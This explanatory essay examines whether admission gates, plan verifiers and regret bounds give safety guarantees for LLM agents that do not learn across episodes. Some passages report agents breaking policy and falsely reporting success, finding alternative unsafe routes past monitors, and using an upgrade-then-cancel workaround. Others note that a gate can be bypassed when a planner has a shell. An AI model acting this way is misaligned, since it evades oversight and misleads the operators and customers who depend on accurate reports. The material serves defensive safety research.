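# Can safety guarantees hold for agent planners that do not learn across episodes?

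## Planners, admission gates and learning across episodes

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks by taking actions, whereas a chatbot only answers. Most current agents are built around a large language model (LLM), which reads the task and proposes a step. A surrounding program turns that step into a call to a tool, such as a database query, a bank transfer or a shell command. The planner is the part of the agent that proposes actions or whole plans. The environment is everything the tools can read or change, plus the user. An episode is one run of a task, from its start state to its end.

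Many agents carry nothing over between episodes, so what went wrong in one task doesn't affect how they handle the next. To make such an agent safer, engineers put an admission gate between the planner and the tools, which allows, blocks or replaces a proposed plan or action before it takes effect. This design is simple and easy to inspect. But a system that never learns from its mistakes may keep making them, which raises the question of what safety guarantees it can have.

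Planners differ in how much they commit to in advance. The planning modes in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) include a predefined mode, in which the agent fixes a complete sequence of steps before executing any, and a sequential mode, in which it takes one step at a time and may change later ones. A gate can check a whole plan only if the planner commits to one in advance, but a gate that checks single actions works with either kind of planner.

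### What an admission gate does

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) illustrate why people want a gate in *Reason Less, Verify More*. They ran customer-service agents for an airline on τ²-bench, a benchmark with a simulated customer and a booking database. Under the airline's written rules, whether an agent may cancel a booking depends on the fare, the timing, the insurance and whether the customer has already flown part of the trip. The model is told to follow these rules, but the cancellation tool does not enforce them and may check only that the reservation exists before cancelling it. When the model misapplies a rule, the forbidden cancellation goes through without an error, and the agent may report success. They found that 78% of the failures they observed with a cheap model were silent in this way.

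Their gate is a small hand-written function that runs before the tool does:

$$g(\text{tool name},\ \text{arguments},\ \text{database state}) \rightarrow \{\text{allow},\ \text{reject}\}$$

The admission gate reads the same database as the agent, writes nothing and calls no model. If it rejects a tool call, the tool does not run, and the agent receives a reason and can plan again.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) defines the gate more generally, as a function that takes the history of effects, the proposed action and the scores of any judges (classifiers that estimate, say, whether an email contains personal data), and returns allow, block or a substitute action. The gate has to decide before the action commits, because some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

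The gate's location also matters. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, announced a commercial gate in March 2026 in *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). The documentation, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, describes a gateway outside the agent's code that intercepts and checks each tool request. If a planner has no other route to the tools, its requests go through the gateway even when it misreads its instructions.

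Some checks called gates are weaker than this. In *Think Before You Act* (2026), a "write gate" examines proposed writes, discards any in which it finds a problem, and asks the model to try again with feedback. After two rejections, the next proposal goes through unchecked. The gate therefore cannot rule out any action, though it may be a sensible way to improve an agent's average performance. The airline gates have a similar but smaller weakness, because the software lets a call through if the gate itself crashes. Reddy and colleagues chose this behavior so that bugs in the gates would not block legitimate work.

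### The agent as a Markov decision process

The standard mathematical model of an agent at work is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, transition probabilities $T(s' \mid s, a)$ and a reward $R(s, a)$. $T$ gives the probability of reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and $R$ scores that step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. In the airline case, the state is the booking database plus the conversation so far, an action is a message or a tool call, and the reward is 1 at the end if the database is correct. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state.

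Real agents rarely see the whole state, so *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses the partially observable version of the model. This version adds a set of observations and the probability of each, and lets the policy depend on what the agent has observed. When a gate is in place, the environment receives the gate's output instead of the planner's raw proposal, so the policy that matters for safety is the combined policy of the planner and the gate.

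### Four meanings of "does not learn"

In the strictest sense, a component that does not learn across episodes has never been trained at all. An LLM planner cannot meet this definition, but a gate can. The gates of Reddy and colleagues come close, because a programmer wrote each of the four rules by hand. A little experience still influenced them, since the researchers chose that set of four by testing with the cheap model and only then held it fixed.

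More often people mean that training or calibration happened once, before deployment. *NOMOS* (2026), for example, uses an LLM to compile a written policy into a gate. For the airline rules, this took 40 model calls and cost about a dollar with a frontier model. The gate then runs without any model, taking about 3 microseconds per decision. In the same tests, an LLM verifier that read the dialogue needed 347 model calls over 250 simulated conversations.

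An LLM planner with frozen weights and an unchanging prompt is also fixed in this sense, but its behavior can still vary between runs. Reddy and colleagues ran each of 50 tasks five times with gpt-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, with its sampling temperature set to zero. They found that 29.6% of runs succeeded, but only 8% of tasks succeeded in all five runs. A fixed rule can be a fixed set of probabilities, so variation in the planner's output is not evidence of learning.

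An agent can also adapt during an episode and then reset. *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes this from improvement that carries over to later tasks. The changes within an episode can be large. An agent may criticise its own work, rewrite its plan when something unexpected happens, or even fine-tune its weights on the current problem. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, adapts and resets in this way if the user switches off its automatic memory. It follows corrections during a session, but the next session starts with a fresh context window (the text available to the model), so the corrections are lost unless someone has added them to the instruction files it loads at the start.

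It can be unclear where one episode ends. In Reflexion, an agent writes down what went wrong and tries again. The agentic-reasoning survey classifies this as within-episode adaptation. Gao and colleagues describe it as storing reflections on past trials to guide future decisions. If each trial is a complete run from the start state, Reflexion carries lessons across episodes, even when every episode is the same task.

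Finally, a system can remember facts and still have a fixed rule. Ray's running example is an assistant that sends email and moves money, under a rule that the total sent to any one recipient must never exceed a cap $c$ on any one day. The gate keeps a running total for each recipient and day, and allows a transfer of $v$ only if

$$\text{spent so far} + v \le c.$$

Suppose the cap is 500 and a morning task sends someone 400. In the afternoon, a new task tries to send the same person 200, and the gate blocks it, though it would have allowed the same request the day before. The rule does not change, but it reads a running total that the earlier episode increased. That total is persistent state, meaning information carried from one episode to the next.

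Commercial gates have only recently begun to take an agent's history into account. InfoQ (2026) reported in August that AWS's older policy language, Cedar, can restrict a single action but cannot describe a sequence, and that a newer language, Dogwood, adds conditions on the agent's history of events. AWS's *Policy sessions and identity propagation* gives the example of allowing at most five tool calls per session. AWS keeps a separate history for each session ID, and the customer's application generates the ID, so the customer determines whether the count persists across episodes. The count restarts at zero if every task gets a new ID, but includes calls from earlier episodes if several tasks share one.

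### Where cross-episode learning begins

Cross-episode learning is a change in how the planner or the gate decides, made on the evidence of earlier episodes. Gao and colleagues write the update as

$$\Pi_{j+1} = f(\Pi_j, \tau_j, r_j),$$

where $\Pi_j$ is the whole agent system at task $j$, $\tau_j$ is the record of what it did, and $r_j$ is the feedback it got. A fixed system is one where $\Pi_{j+1} = \Pi_j$ whatever happened.

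An agent can change across episodes even when its weights are frozen. *EvoTest* (2025) has an agent play the same text game repeatedly. After each playthrough, the method analyses the transcript and revises the agent's policy, memory, tool-use routines and settings without fine-tuning. In a milder form of this, Claude Code with automatic memory on writes notes for itself from the user's corrections and loads an index of them at the start of every later session.

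Those notes are stored facts too, and the frozen weights are a fixed rule for reading them. One can rewrite any learner as a fixed function of a large enough stored state, so the line between persistent state and learning is partly a convention. It is probably most useful to draw it between the situation and the standard by which the agent judges that situation. The day's total is part of the situation, and a gate needs it to apply the spending rule. A note that this user's refund requests are usually fine, or an alarm threshold that moved after too many false alarms, changes the standard. Gao and colleagues' notation fits this reading, since they define the agent's policy by its model and context together, so a new entry in memory makes a new policy. Some cases are still hard to classify, such as a list of blocked addresses that grows after each incident.

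Both halves of the definition matter. A vendor who swaps in a newer model has changed the planner, which is then no longer fixed, but if nothing from the agent's earlier runs prompted the swap then it isn't cross-episode learning. An engineer who reads last month's incident logs and rewrites the gate has made the system learn across episodes, although no algorithm did the learning. (Gao and colleagues' own term, "self-evolving agent", is narrower, because it also requires some self-initiated exploration or learning.)

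The planner and the gate can differ in whether they learn across episodes. Claude Code with memory on, for example, is a learning planner that can run behind a fixed gate. Anthropic warns that the model treats its notes and instruction files as context and may not follow them. For anything that must not happen, the company points users to a hook, a script that runs before a tool call and can block it whatever the model decides. In principle, an engineer could also put a learning gate in front of a planner that never changes, since the guardrails that Ray surveys include adaptive, lifelong ones. The claim that "the agent doesn't learn" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies the planner, the gate or both.

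### Guarantees and assurance

A guarantee is a statement proved under stated assumptions, for example that the system never does X, or does X with probability at most $\varepsilon$. Some guarantees concern safety properties, which are requirements whose every violation shows up after finitely many steps. Others concern performance, such as a bound on regret, which is the total value lost over many episodes compared with a stated reference policy. Assurance is the whole case for believing that a deployed system is safe enough to run, and a guarantee is at most one part of that case.

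In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray uses "certified" to mean either that the gate enforces the policy on every stream of proposals, assuming the facts it reads are correct, or that a bound on average risk holds under explicit statistical assumptions. Ray expressly excludes universal safety in the everyday sense.

Reddy and colleagues claim that an airline gate blocks a known forbidden write whenever the rule applies. This ensures safety only if the code expresses the written rule correctly, since a gate can perfectly enforce a wrong specification. Their own audit found that one gate was right in all 161 of its rejections, while another was right in only 5% of its rejections. Translation can also go wrong much earlier. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, reports that on one benchmark only 24.8% to 34.2% of LLM translations from plain language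 into a formal planning language had the right meaning.

Blocking bad actions is also weak evidence that an agent will complete its task. Dantas and colleagues measure this with the safe success rate, the share of tasks that the agent completes correctly without violating the safety property. In one study they review, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly because they found other unsafe routes. The reviewers ask for a replication of this single study. On a related benchmark, Reddy and colleagues found that their gates raised the success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with new random seeds gave almost the same gain. A gate can therefore help or hinder the task, and we can't tell which from its safety guarantee.

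### A storage agent

Suppose an agent runs once a night at a company site to find old files and free the space they take up, with each night being one episode. It can either archive the files or delete them. Archiving is worth 0.6 (in arbitrary units), and anyone can undo it. Deletion is worth 1.0 if the site has backups, but if it has none, the files are permanently lost.

In MDP terms, the state includes the files on the disk and whether backups of them exist. The planner does not observe the backups directly, but the system can read a backup record. The gate permits deletion only when there is a trusted record, meaning one that the gate treats as true. Without such a record, the gate blocks the deletion, even though the site may well have good backups. The planner can still propose to archive the files. Because the planner and gate are both fixed, they apply the same rule every night.

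## Safety properties that a fixed gate can enforce

If the storage agent's gate can apply its backup rule correctly on the first night, it can do so on the thousandth without any improvement in between. The same argument works for a large class of requirements. Its practical value depends on how many real requirements belong to that class and whether someone has written them down correctly.

### Safety and liveness

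Think of an agent's history as a sequence of actions that have taken effect, and of a requirement as the set $P$ of infinite sequences that are acceptable. A bad prefix is a finite sequence that no continuation can rescue. Once the agent has produced one, it has broken the requirement whatever it does next. A requirement is a safety property if every unacceptable sequence starts with a bad prefix. Writing $x_{\le n}$ for the first $n$ actions of a sequence $x$, this means

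$$x \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists n\ \forall y:\ x_{\le n}\,y \notin P.$$

Ray uses this definition, which goes back to Alpern and Schneider (1987). "Never delete a file without a trusted backup record" is a safety property, because the forbidden deletion completes a bad prefix. A spending cap is also a safety property, because the agent breaks it when total spending passes the limit.

A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for example that the agent eventually frees space on every full disk. No finite history can violate this requirement, since the agent might still free the space later. Adding a deadline turns it into a safety property, because a disk that is still full after a week violates "free the space within a week".

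An agent that does nothing will never break the backup rule or the spending cap, but it will also never free any space. A useless agent can therefore satisfy safety properties of this kind.

### The induction proof

Suppose the gate keeps a history of the actions that have taken effect, and let $h_t$ be that history after $t$ proposals. When the planner proposes an action $a$, the gate checks whether $h_t a$ would be a bad prefix. If so, the gate blocks the action and $h_{t+1} = h_t$. Otherwise the action runs and $h_{t+1} = h_t a$.

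Induction on $t$ shows that the history $h_t$ never contains a bad prefix. The empty history $h_0$ contains none unless the requirement is impossible to satisfy. If $h_t$ contains none, neither does $h_{t+1}$, because it is either $h_t$ unchanged or an extension that the gate has checked.

If a requirement concerns single episodes, the history starts empty each time and the proof applies to each episode separately. If it spans episodes, each episode starts with the history left by the previous one. In both cases the guarantee is as strong after a million episodes as after one, because there is no small chance of error at each step that could add up.

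The proof does not depend on whether the planner learns. The planner is only a source of proposals, so the result covers a frozen LLM, an LLM that updates itself after every task, and an LLM under an attacker's control. The proof still assumes some facts about the rest of the system.

Every action has to go through the gate. If the planner also has a shell and can find the bank's credentials on disk, it can move money without any check. When several tasks run in parallel, the gate also has to check and record actions one at a time, or two transfers could both pass because each was checked against the same outdated total.

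The gate also has to read the relevant facts correctly. Ray's proof takes as given a fixed set of yes-or-no facts from a source it calls an oracle. A lookup in a well-kept database comes close to such an oracle. Whether an email contains personal data is harder to determine, because only a fallible classifier can judge it, so the best available guarantee is statistical and calibrated on past data.

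Finally, blocking has to be safe. Ray models a block as an action with no external effect, and leaves out delays, retries and the planner's memory of the block. This is reasonable for the storage agent on most nights. But if the disk fills up while the gate is blocking deletions, the site's database may stop accepting writes, and the block will have contributed to the harm. Real-time deadlines are worse, because time keeps passing while the gate blocks.

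Blocking an action can also change what the agent tries next. This can't cause a violation when the gate relies on exact facts, because it checks the next proposal too, but it can when the gate relies on a fallible judge. Ray reran 389 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on tool-using agents, with and without a gate based on a small LLM judge. The attack succeeded only without the gate in 34 tasks and only with it in 5, so the gate was a clear net benefit but created some new failures.

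### What no gate can enforce

Schneider showed in 2000 that monitors that watch a program as it runs can enforce only safety properties. Ray proves a similar result for gates in front of irreversible tool calls.

Ray requires a gate to be sound and transparent. A gate is sound if the history never contains a bad prefix, whatever the planner proposes. It is transparent if it never blocks or alters any step of a sequence that complies with the requirement. Without transparency, the problem is trivial for most rules, since a gate that blocks everything is sound. The theorem is that a gate can be both if and only if the requirement is a safety property and the gate can recognise good prefixes using the memory and facts available to it.

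The "if" direction follows from the induction proof and the fact that a compliant sequence has no bad prefix, so the gate never blocks it. For the "only if" direction, suppose the requirement is not a safety property. Then some unacceptable sequence $x$ has no bad prefix, which means that every prefix of $x$ is also the beginning of some acceptable sequence. If the actions of $x$ are proposed one by one, a transparent gate has to allow each of them. It therefore allows all of $x$, and the requirement fails. Ray shows that neither making random decisions nor replacing proposed actions helps the gate.

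Ray's example is the rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. If the gate blocks a payment that the planner was going to confirm, it has interfered with a planner that would have followed the rule. If the gate allows a payment and no confirmation ever comes, the money can't be recovered.

Edit automata, which Ligatti, Bauer and Walker described in 2005, can enforce this rule by holding the payment back until the confirmation arrives. This only works if the system can delay an action, but Ray's gate has to decide immediately. An engineer might instead change the rule to "No payment without an earlier confirmation", which is a safety property that a gate can easily enforce. The new rule suits only cases where the confirmation can come first.

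Gates of this kind were used earlier in reinforcement learning, where they are called shields. Alshiekh and colleagues (2018) built a shield automatically from a specification in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. The shield intercepts a learned policy's unsafe actions before they reach the environment. Ray presents the admission gate as a development of this work. Shields assume a finite model of the environment, whereas Ray's gate handles unbounded data such as amounts and recipients. A gate still needs a model of the environment when the environment can change without the agent acting. For example, a fast-moving vehicle must brake well before a collision to prevent it, and a gate can only determine when braking must start if it can predict what happens next.

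### A cap that spans several episodes

Ray's daily transfer cap covers more than one episode, so a fixed gate needs a record of earlier transfers to enforce it. Suppose the cap is 100 per recipient per day, and three tasks on the same day each send 40 to the same person. The transfers total 120, which exceeds the cap even though each one is below it.

| Episode | Check on this episode alone | Total before | Check with a running total |
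|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 ≤ 100, allow | 0 | 0 + 40 ≤ 100, allow |
| 2 | 40 ≤ 100, allow | 40 | 40 + 40 ≤ 100, allow |
| 3 | 40 ≤ 100, allow | 80 | 80 + 40 > 100, block |

The per-episode check allows all three transfers, which bring the day's total to 120. Each episode is acceptable by itself, but the total violates the rule for the day. By Ray's theorem, a gate whose memory is empty at the start of every episode can't enforce a rule about the whole day, because it can't recognise the rule's good prefixes. The planner doesn't need to keep any memory between episodes.

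The gate needs little persistent state. A trusted clock supplies the day, and each recipient gets a new counter each day, starting at zero, so nothing has to be reset at midnight. Each counter can stop at one above the cap, because it doesn't have to record how far past the cap a total has gone.

### Checking a whole plan before it runs

A gate that checks actions one at a time can stop an agent partway through a plan. For example, an agent might upgrade a booking as a step towards a cancellation, which the gate then blocks. To avoid this, *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) verifies the whole plan before any tool runs.

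In Soteria, the LLM writes its plan in a small programming language. A plan consists of stages. Each stage makes at most one tool call, and conditions called guards then decide which stage comes next. Dafny, an automated program verifier, then tries to prove three things about the plan. The proofs use $\Sigma(s)$, which stands for everything known about the plan's variables on arrival at stage $s$, based on the guaranteed properties of earlier tools' results.

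- **Tool contracts.** Each tool $a$ has a precondition $P_a$, such as "the amount is positive". Whenever the plan calls $a$ with arguments $v$ under guard $g$, the precondition has to follow from what is known: $\Sigma(s) \wedge g \Rightarrow P_a(v)$.
- **Progress.** The plan must not get stuck. Every stage has to be reachable, and at least one of the guards leading out of it has to hold: $\Sigma(s) \Rightarrow g_1 \vee \dots \vee g_n$.
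- **Policy compliance.** The verifier keeps a log of the calls along each path through the plan. At every end point, it has to prove that the log satisfies every policy rule.

He and colleagues give the example of a plan for cancelling a flight. The plan looks up the reservation, works out how long ago the customer booked, and cancels if it was 24 hours or less. It passes the guard check, because "24 hours or less" and "more than 24 hours" cover every case. But the airline also requires a check that the customer hasn't flown any part of the trip. The log contains no such check on the path to the cancellation, so Dafny rejects the plan. The LLM gets the name of the broken rule and tries again, up to eight times in the main experiments.

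When no attempt passes, Soteria runs the best partly verified plan. The LLM that carries out the plan may also depart from it. Soteria therefore also has an ordinary admission gate, SpecMonitor, which checks each tool call against the rules before the call runs.

Verifying whole plans makes a limited kind of liveness possible. One of Soteria's rules requires the agent to read a file back after writing it. No gate on single actions can ensure this, since the read comes after the write. The plan verifier can prove that a read follows the write on every path through the plan. This is consistent with Ray's theorem. Soteria's plans contain no loops, so "eventually" means "before this plan ends", and the proof only helps if the agent follows the plan. If the agent stops following it after the write, Soteria can detect the missing read at the end of the task, but the write has already happened.

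He and colleagues tested Soteria with four LLMs on 207 tasks covering airline service, retail service and general tool use. Soteria never broke an encoded rule, while the alternatives they tried avoided violations in at most 93% of tasks for any model and benchmark. Soteria completed 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points more tasks without a violation than the best alternative. The largest gain was with Claude Opus 4.6 on retail tasks, where the rate rose from 46.5% to 90.4%. Without a plan, that model often looked up everything it needed and then handed the customer over to a human.

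The gain is less certain on the airline tasks with the smaller model GPT-5.4-mini and only three planning retries. Over five repeated runs, Soteria succeeded in 50.8% of tasks. AgentSpec, a rule-based monitor that does no planning, succeeded in 48.0%, and the confidence intervals overlap. With this model, each airline task also costs about four times as much with Soteria as with no guardrail.

In an ablation with GPT-5.4-mini on the airline tasks, there were 13 violations with an unverified plan and 10 with a verified one. Only SpecMonitor reduced violations to zero. The safety guarantee therefore depends on the run-time gate, and the verified plan mostly gives the agent a permitted route to follow when the gate blocks it.

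### How much of a policy a gate can cover

A guarantee for safety properties is of little use if few real requirements can be written as exact rules. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) examines whether they can in three studies of symbolic guardrails, which are checks that code can decide by logic without calling a model.

A review of 80 benchmarks for the safety and security of agents found that 61% gave the agent no safety requirements and another 24% gave only vague goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without saying what that means. Nobody can write a gate for goals that vague. The few benchmarks with general, checkable rules all concerned agents with a narrow job and a limited set of tools.

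They then went through the written rules for three such agents, one by one. Symbolic checks could enforce 42 of 51 requirements for the airline agent in τ²-bench, 17 of 18 for an in-car voice assistant (CAR-bench) and 34 of 57 for an assistant that handles medical records (MedAgentBench), or 74% overall. Most of the checks are simple, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it. Only 5 of the 93 enforceable requirements needed more elaborate checks, such as tracking the order of calls or the flow of information.

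The remaining requirements were about tone, not making things up, following a set procedure in conversation, or common sense. For example, the airline agent may not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, and someone has to judge what counts as asking.

The 74% figure probably doesn't apply to agents in general. Hong and colleagues had to choose benchmarks with checkable rules because the others had nothing to classify. They also had LLMs generate a safety policy for MedAgentBench, which had none. For narrow commercial agents, they consider 74% a lower bound, since other people might find ways to enforce rules that they could not. For a general-purpose agent with a shell and a browser, the share could be much lower.

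The third study tested the agents with and without the gates. The gates prevent every violation of the rules they encode, so the useful results are how often agents broke those rules without a gate and how the gate affected task success.

| Benchmark and model | Tasks with a violation, no gate | Success, no gate | Success, with gate | p-value for success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% | 0.18 |
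| τ²-bench airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% | 1.00 |
| CAR-bench, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% | < 0.01 |
| MedAgentBench, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% | < 0.01 |

All of these agents had the full policy in their prompt and still broke it regularly. Success went up in every row, although the airline differences could easily be due to chance with only 50 tasks. Hong and colleagues suggest that the error message helps. When a gate blocks a call and explains why, the agent can try something else instead of finishing with the wrong result. This adaptation happens within an episode and requires no memory of earlier tasks.

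A sceptic might point out that "zero violations" is close to circular, because the same rules do the blocking and the counting. Bui, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, have a more independent measure. Their gate is about 250 lines of Python that check household-robot plans against rules like "open the container before putting something in it". They measured success by whether a separate simulator accepted each step, a signal that the gate never sees. The share of successful steps rose for every planner they tested, by up to 0.11. (Their own planner does learn across episodes, since it stores plans that worked, but the gate in this test is fixed.)

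An LLM could check the actions instead, which would also cover the vaguer requirements. Dantas and colleagues report one study in which an LLM critic reached up to 90% recall with no false alarms. That is good for a reviewer, but it still misses at least a tenth of the problems. They also note that a model that produces an unsafe plan can justify it when asked to review it.

*VerAct* (Nguyen) compared ways of checking agents' actions over 28,080 episodes with four LLMs. In VerAct, an LLM proposes actions and symbolic rules check them against limits such as medication doses and financial thresholds. It succeeded without violations in 80.1% of episodes, compared with 15.4% for guardrails that relied on generated code. Having LLMs verify their own actions made performance 41% worse, mainly because they confused times (62.9%) or made arithmetic errors (33.5%). Enforcing a daily transfer cap requires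 both skills, because the checker has to track the date and add up the transfers. A counter does both reliably with almost no computation.

### Safe but stuck

The induction proof assumes that the agent starts in a safe state. *SiLR* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that starts in an unsafe one. The agent controls a simulated power grid in which some lines are already overloaded, and bringing them all back within their limits takes several actions.

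The most cautious gate allows an action only if no line is overloaded afterwards. Zhou and colleagues ran 21 episodes with this gate, and the agent recovered in none of them. On their full benchmark, it recovered in 0 of 120. They selected scenarios that need more than one action, so any first action leaves the grid overloaded and the gate blocks it. The agent never gets to a second action, and the grid stays overloaded even though the gate has enforced its rule. Given how the scenarios were selected, this result is more a matter of logic than a discovery.

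SiLR's gate requires less. It tries each action on a copy of the simulator and allows it if no new line becomes overloaded and no overloaded line gets worse, apart from a small tolerance. With this gate, the agent recovered in 21 of 21 episodes and in 120 of 120 on the full benchmark. Without a gate, the same LLM recovered in only 1 of 21. It carried nothing over between episodes in either case. At each step, the gate's refusals made the agent keep looking for a better action instead of committing to a poor one.

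A gate that only requires the total overload not to rise can let one line get much worse. Two lines with overloads of 10 and 10 could change to 19 and 0.1, which lowers the total from 20 to 19.1 but nearly doubles the overload on the first line. Zhou and colleagues prove that no single score avoids this problem. Some pairs of states are not comparable, because each is worse than the other on some line, but a single number always ranks them or makes them equal. The best gate based on a total recovered in 9 of 21 episodes, and in 96 of 120 on the full benchmark.

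SiLR also proves by induction that if the simulator predicts the real grid correctly, no line that starts within its limit ever becomes overloaded, whatever the LLM proposes. The bound on existing overloads is weaker because the tolerance compounds. At 5% per action, a line could be about 48% worse after the eight steps of an episode.

The proof does not show that the grid will recover. Recovery depends on the LLM proposing good actions, and a gate that blocked every action would satisfy the same proof. Recovery in all 120 episodes is good evidence that this LLM could restore the grid in this simulator, but it is experimental evidence rather than a proven guarantee.

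### When the specification is wrong

The most serious objection to all of these results is that a gate enforces the rule as written, which may not be what anyone wanted. The studies provide some evidence for this objection.

He and colleagues had an LLM draft the rules for Soteria, then checked them by hand against each clause of the policy. This took a few hours per benchmark and produced between 24 and 41 rules for each. When they audited the results, they still found missing or wrongly encoded rules, which they corrected. The reported zero violations are therefore relative to rules they had improved after looking at the test results, and new tasks could well expose further errors.

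An example from He et al. suggests a gap that may remain. An agent without a gate set out to cancel a booking that wasn't eligible. It upgraded the booking to business class, which the rules allow customers to cancel, and then cancelled it. He et al. call this an unintended workaround that the policy doesn't permit. Soteria would have stopped that run, because the agent had also skipped the check for flown segments. But the formal cancellation rule only checks whether a looked-up reservation is in business class. An agent that upgraded the booking, looked it up again and checked for flown segments would seem to satisfy the rule.

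Making a vague requirement exact can also change its meaning. Hong and colleagues mention that an engineer could enforce the compensation rule by blocking the compensation tool until the customer's reply exactly matches the word "compensation". A gate can enforce that perfectly, but it would also turn away nearly everyone who asks in a full sentence. In another benchmark, they found two almost identical questions about a sales lead. The agent was supposed to answer one and refuse the other as a privacy violation. No rule could satisfy both, because the benchmark's designers had not settled what they wanted.

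Software can find some of these errors. A basic test checks whether a rule could ever block anything, since a rule that never applies is probably a mistake. Ray shows that no algorithm can answer this question for every rule if the rules can use two counters that go up and down and can test them for zero. If the counters only go up and the rules compare them only with fixed limits, an algorithm can always answer it, at least in principle. Daily caps, rate limits and bans on sending anything after the user revokes access all fall into this simpler class. But the test can't detect a rule that applies to the wrong thing, like the one about business class.

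One advantage of fixed rules is that people can inspect and correct them. A person can read 24 short formulas in an afternoon and argue about each one. He et al. still missed some mistakes when they checked their rules by hand, but they could correct the rules once an audit of the results had exposed the mistakes. The disadvantage is that a wrong rule fails the same way every time. Suppose the storage agent's backup record lists a backup that someone has since erased. The gate will permit the deletion, and it will do the same at every other site with a stale record, even after the first loss, unless a person notices the loss and revises the rule.

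## The regret and improvement bounds a fixed planner lacks

The storage agent can also repeat a mistake that breaks no rule. If it has two safe ways to archive files and picks the worse one, the gate allows the choice, and a fixed planner will make it again the next night. Each loss may be small, but they add up. Regret measures the total, and learning planners can have guarantees on it that a fixed planner usually can't.

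### Regret needs a reference policy

Over $K$ episodes, the regret of an agent is

$$\mathrm{Reg}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left[ V_k(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - V_k(\pi_k) \right],$$

where $\pi_k$ is the policy the agent uses in episode $k$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy, and $V_k$ is the expected value of episode $k$ under a policy. If regret grows in proportion to $K$, it is linear, and the agent keeps losing about the same amount per episode forever. If it grows more slowly than $K$, it is sublinear, and the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. Most regret guarantees promise sublinear growth.

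A regret figure means little until someone names the reference policy. The usual choice is the best policy in some class, but the classes differ a lot. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) uses the best policy among those that meet a safety constraint. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) concerns an agent that can hand control to mentors, who are trusted people or policies, and the reference there is the best mentor. An agent could have no regret at all against a mediocre mentor and still do much worse than the best safe policy. (Regret can also count constraint violations in place of lost value.)

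Regret also depends on which history the reference policy gets. Suppose the storage agent wipes a disk on the first night, and the site never recovers. Every later plan is worth nothing, so the agent does as well as any other plan that starts from the wiped disk. But it loses value every night compared with an agent that archived from the beginning. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) show in *Where Should Learning Live?* that the gap between these two comparisons can be as large as possible. In one of their examples, with $T$ rounds and a loss of at most 1 per round, regret is zero if the reference starts from the agent's own state each time, and $T-1$ if the reference has its own history. The second measure, called policy regret, is more useful for safety because it counts permanent damage. In the formula above, $V_k(\pi_{\text{ref}})$ therefore means the value of episode $k$ if the reference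 policy had run from the start.

### Two sites that look the same

Suppose the storage agent has two archive tools, A and B. Anyone can undo what either tool does, so the gate allows both. On some sites A is worth 0.6 a night and B is worth 0.2, and on others the values are reversed. The difference comes from the storage hardware, which the planner can't observe, so both kinds of site look the same to it.

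A fixed planner picks A with some probability $\alpha$, which is the same every night. Its expected loss per night, compared with always using the better tool, is

$$0.4\,(1-\alpha) \text{ where A is better}, \qquad 0.4\,\alpha \text{ where B is better}.$$

The two losses add up to 0.4 for any $\alpha$, so at least one of them is 0.2 or more. After $K$ nights, the planner's regret is at least $0.2K$ on one of the two sites, which is 200 after 1,000 nights. Over the same 1,000 nights, a planner that always uses A has a regret of 0 on one site and 400 on the other. A planner that tosses a coin has a regret of 200 on both, and no fixed rule has a better worst case.

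The proof also holds if $\alpha$ changes from night to night. A planner that alternates between the tools, or follows any other schedule set in advance, has a probability $\alpha_k$ on night $k$. Its total losses on the two sites still add up to $0.4K$, so one of them is at least $0.2K$. To avoid this bound, the planner's choice must depend on something that differs between the sites, and the only difference here is how well the tools worked.

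This is a worst-case result, so a fixed planner can still do well on some sites. If A is better on nine sites out of ten, a planner that always uses A loses only 0.04 a night on average across the sites, although the owners of the tenth site lose 0.4 every night.

### Stale memories and a floor on regret

*RegimeCouncil* (Kang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar bound for an assistant that stores facts about a user, such as the city they live in. Facts go out of date without anyone correcting the record, and the prompt looks the same whether the stored fact is current or stale. For each question, the assistant has to decide whether to use the record or answer without it.

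They compare policies that see only the current context with policies that also use the outcomes of earlier questions. Any policy in the first group has an average regret of at least

$$p\,q\,\Delta.$$

Here $p$ is the share of questions for which current and stale records look alike, and $q$ is the share of those questions that fall in the rarer of the two cases, so $q$ is at most ½. $\Delta$ is a lower bound, for every action, on the sum of its loss when the record is current and its loss when the record is stale. The proof has the same structure as the one for the archive tools, and randomising doesn't help either. With $p = 1$, $q = ½$ and $\Delta = 0.4$, the floor is 0.2 per episode.

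This result is stronger than the two-site bound in one respect. With two sites, a fixed planner may be lucky and run only on the one that suits it. In the memory problem, both cases occur within one stream of questions, so a policy that sees only the context can't avoid the loss by luck. Kang and colleagues also point out that a more capable model doesn't reduce the minimum loss, because the prompt lacks the necessary information.

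A simple policy that uses history does much better. For each fact, it stores whether using the record helped last time, and uses the record again only if it did. Its total regret is at most $(S+N)m$, where $N$ is the number of facts, $S$ is the number of times any of them changes, and $m$ is the most times one fact can come up before feedback on it arrives. With 16 facts that each change once, and feedback after every question, the bound is 32 however long the stream runs. A policy with a regret floor of 0.2 per question would exceed that total after 160 questions.

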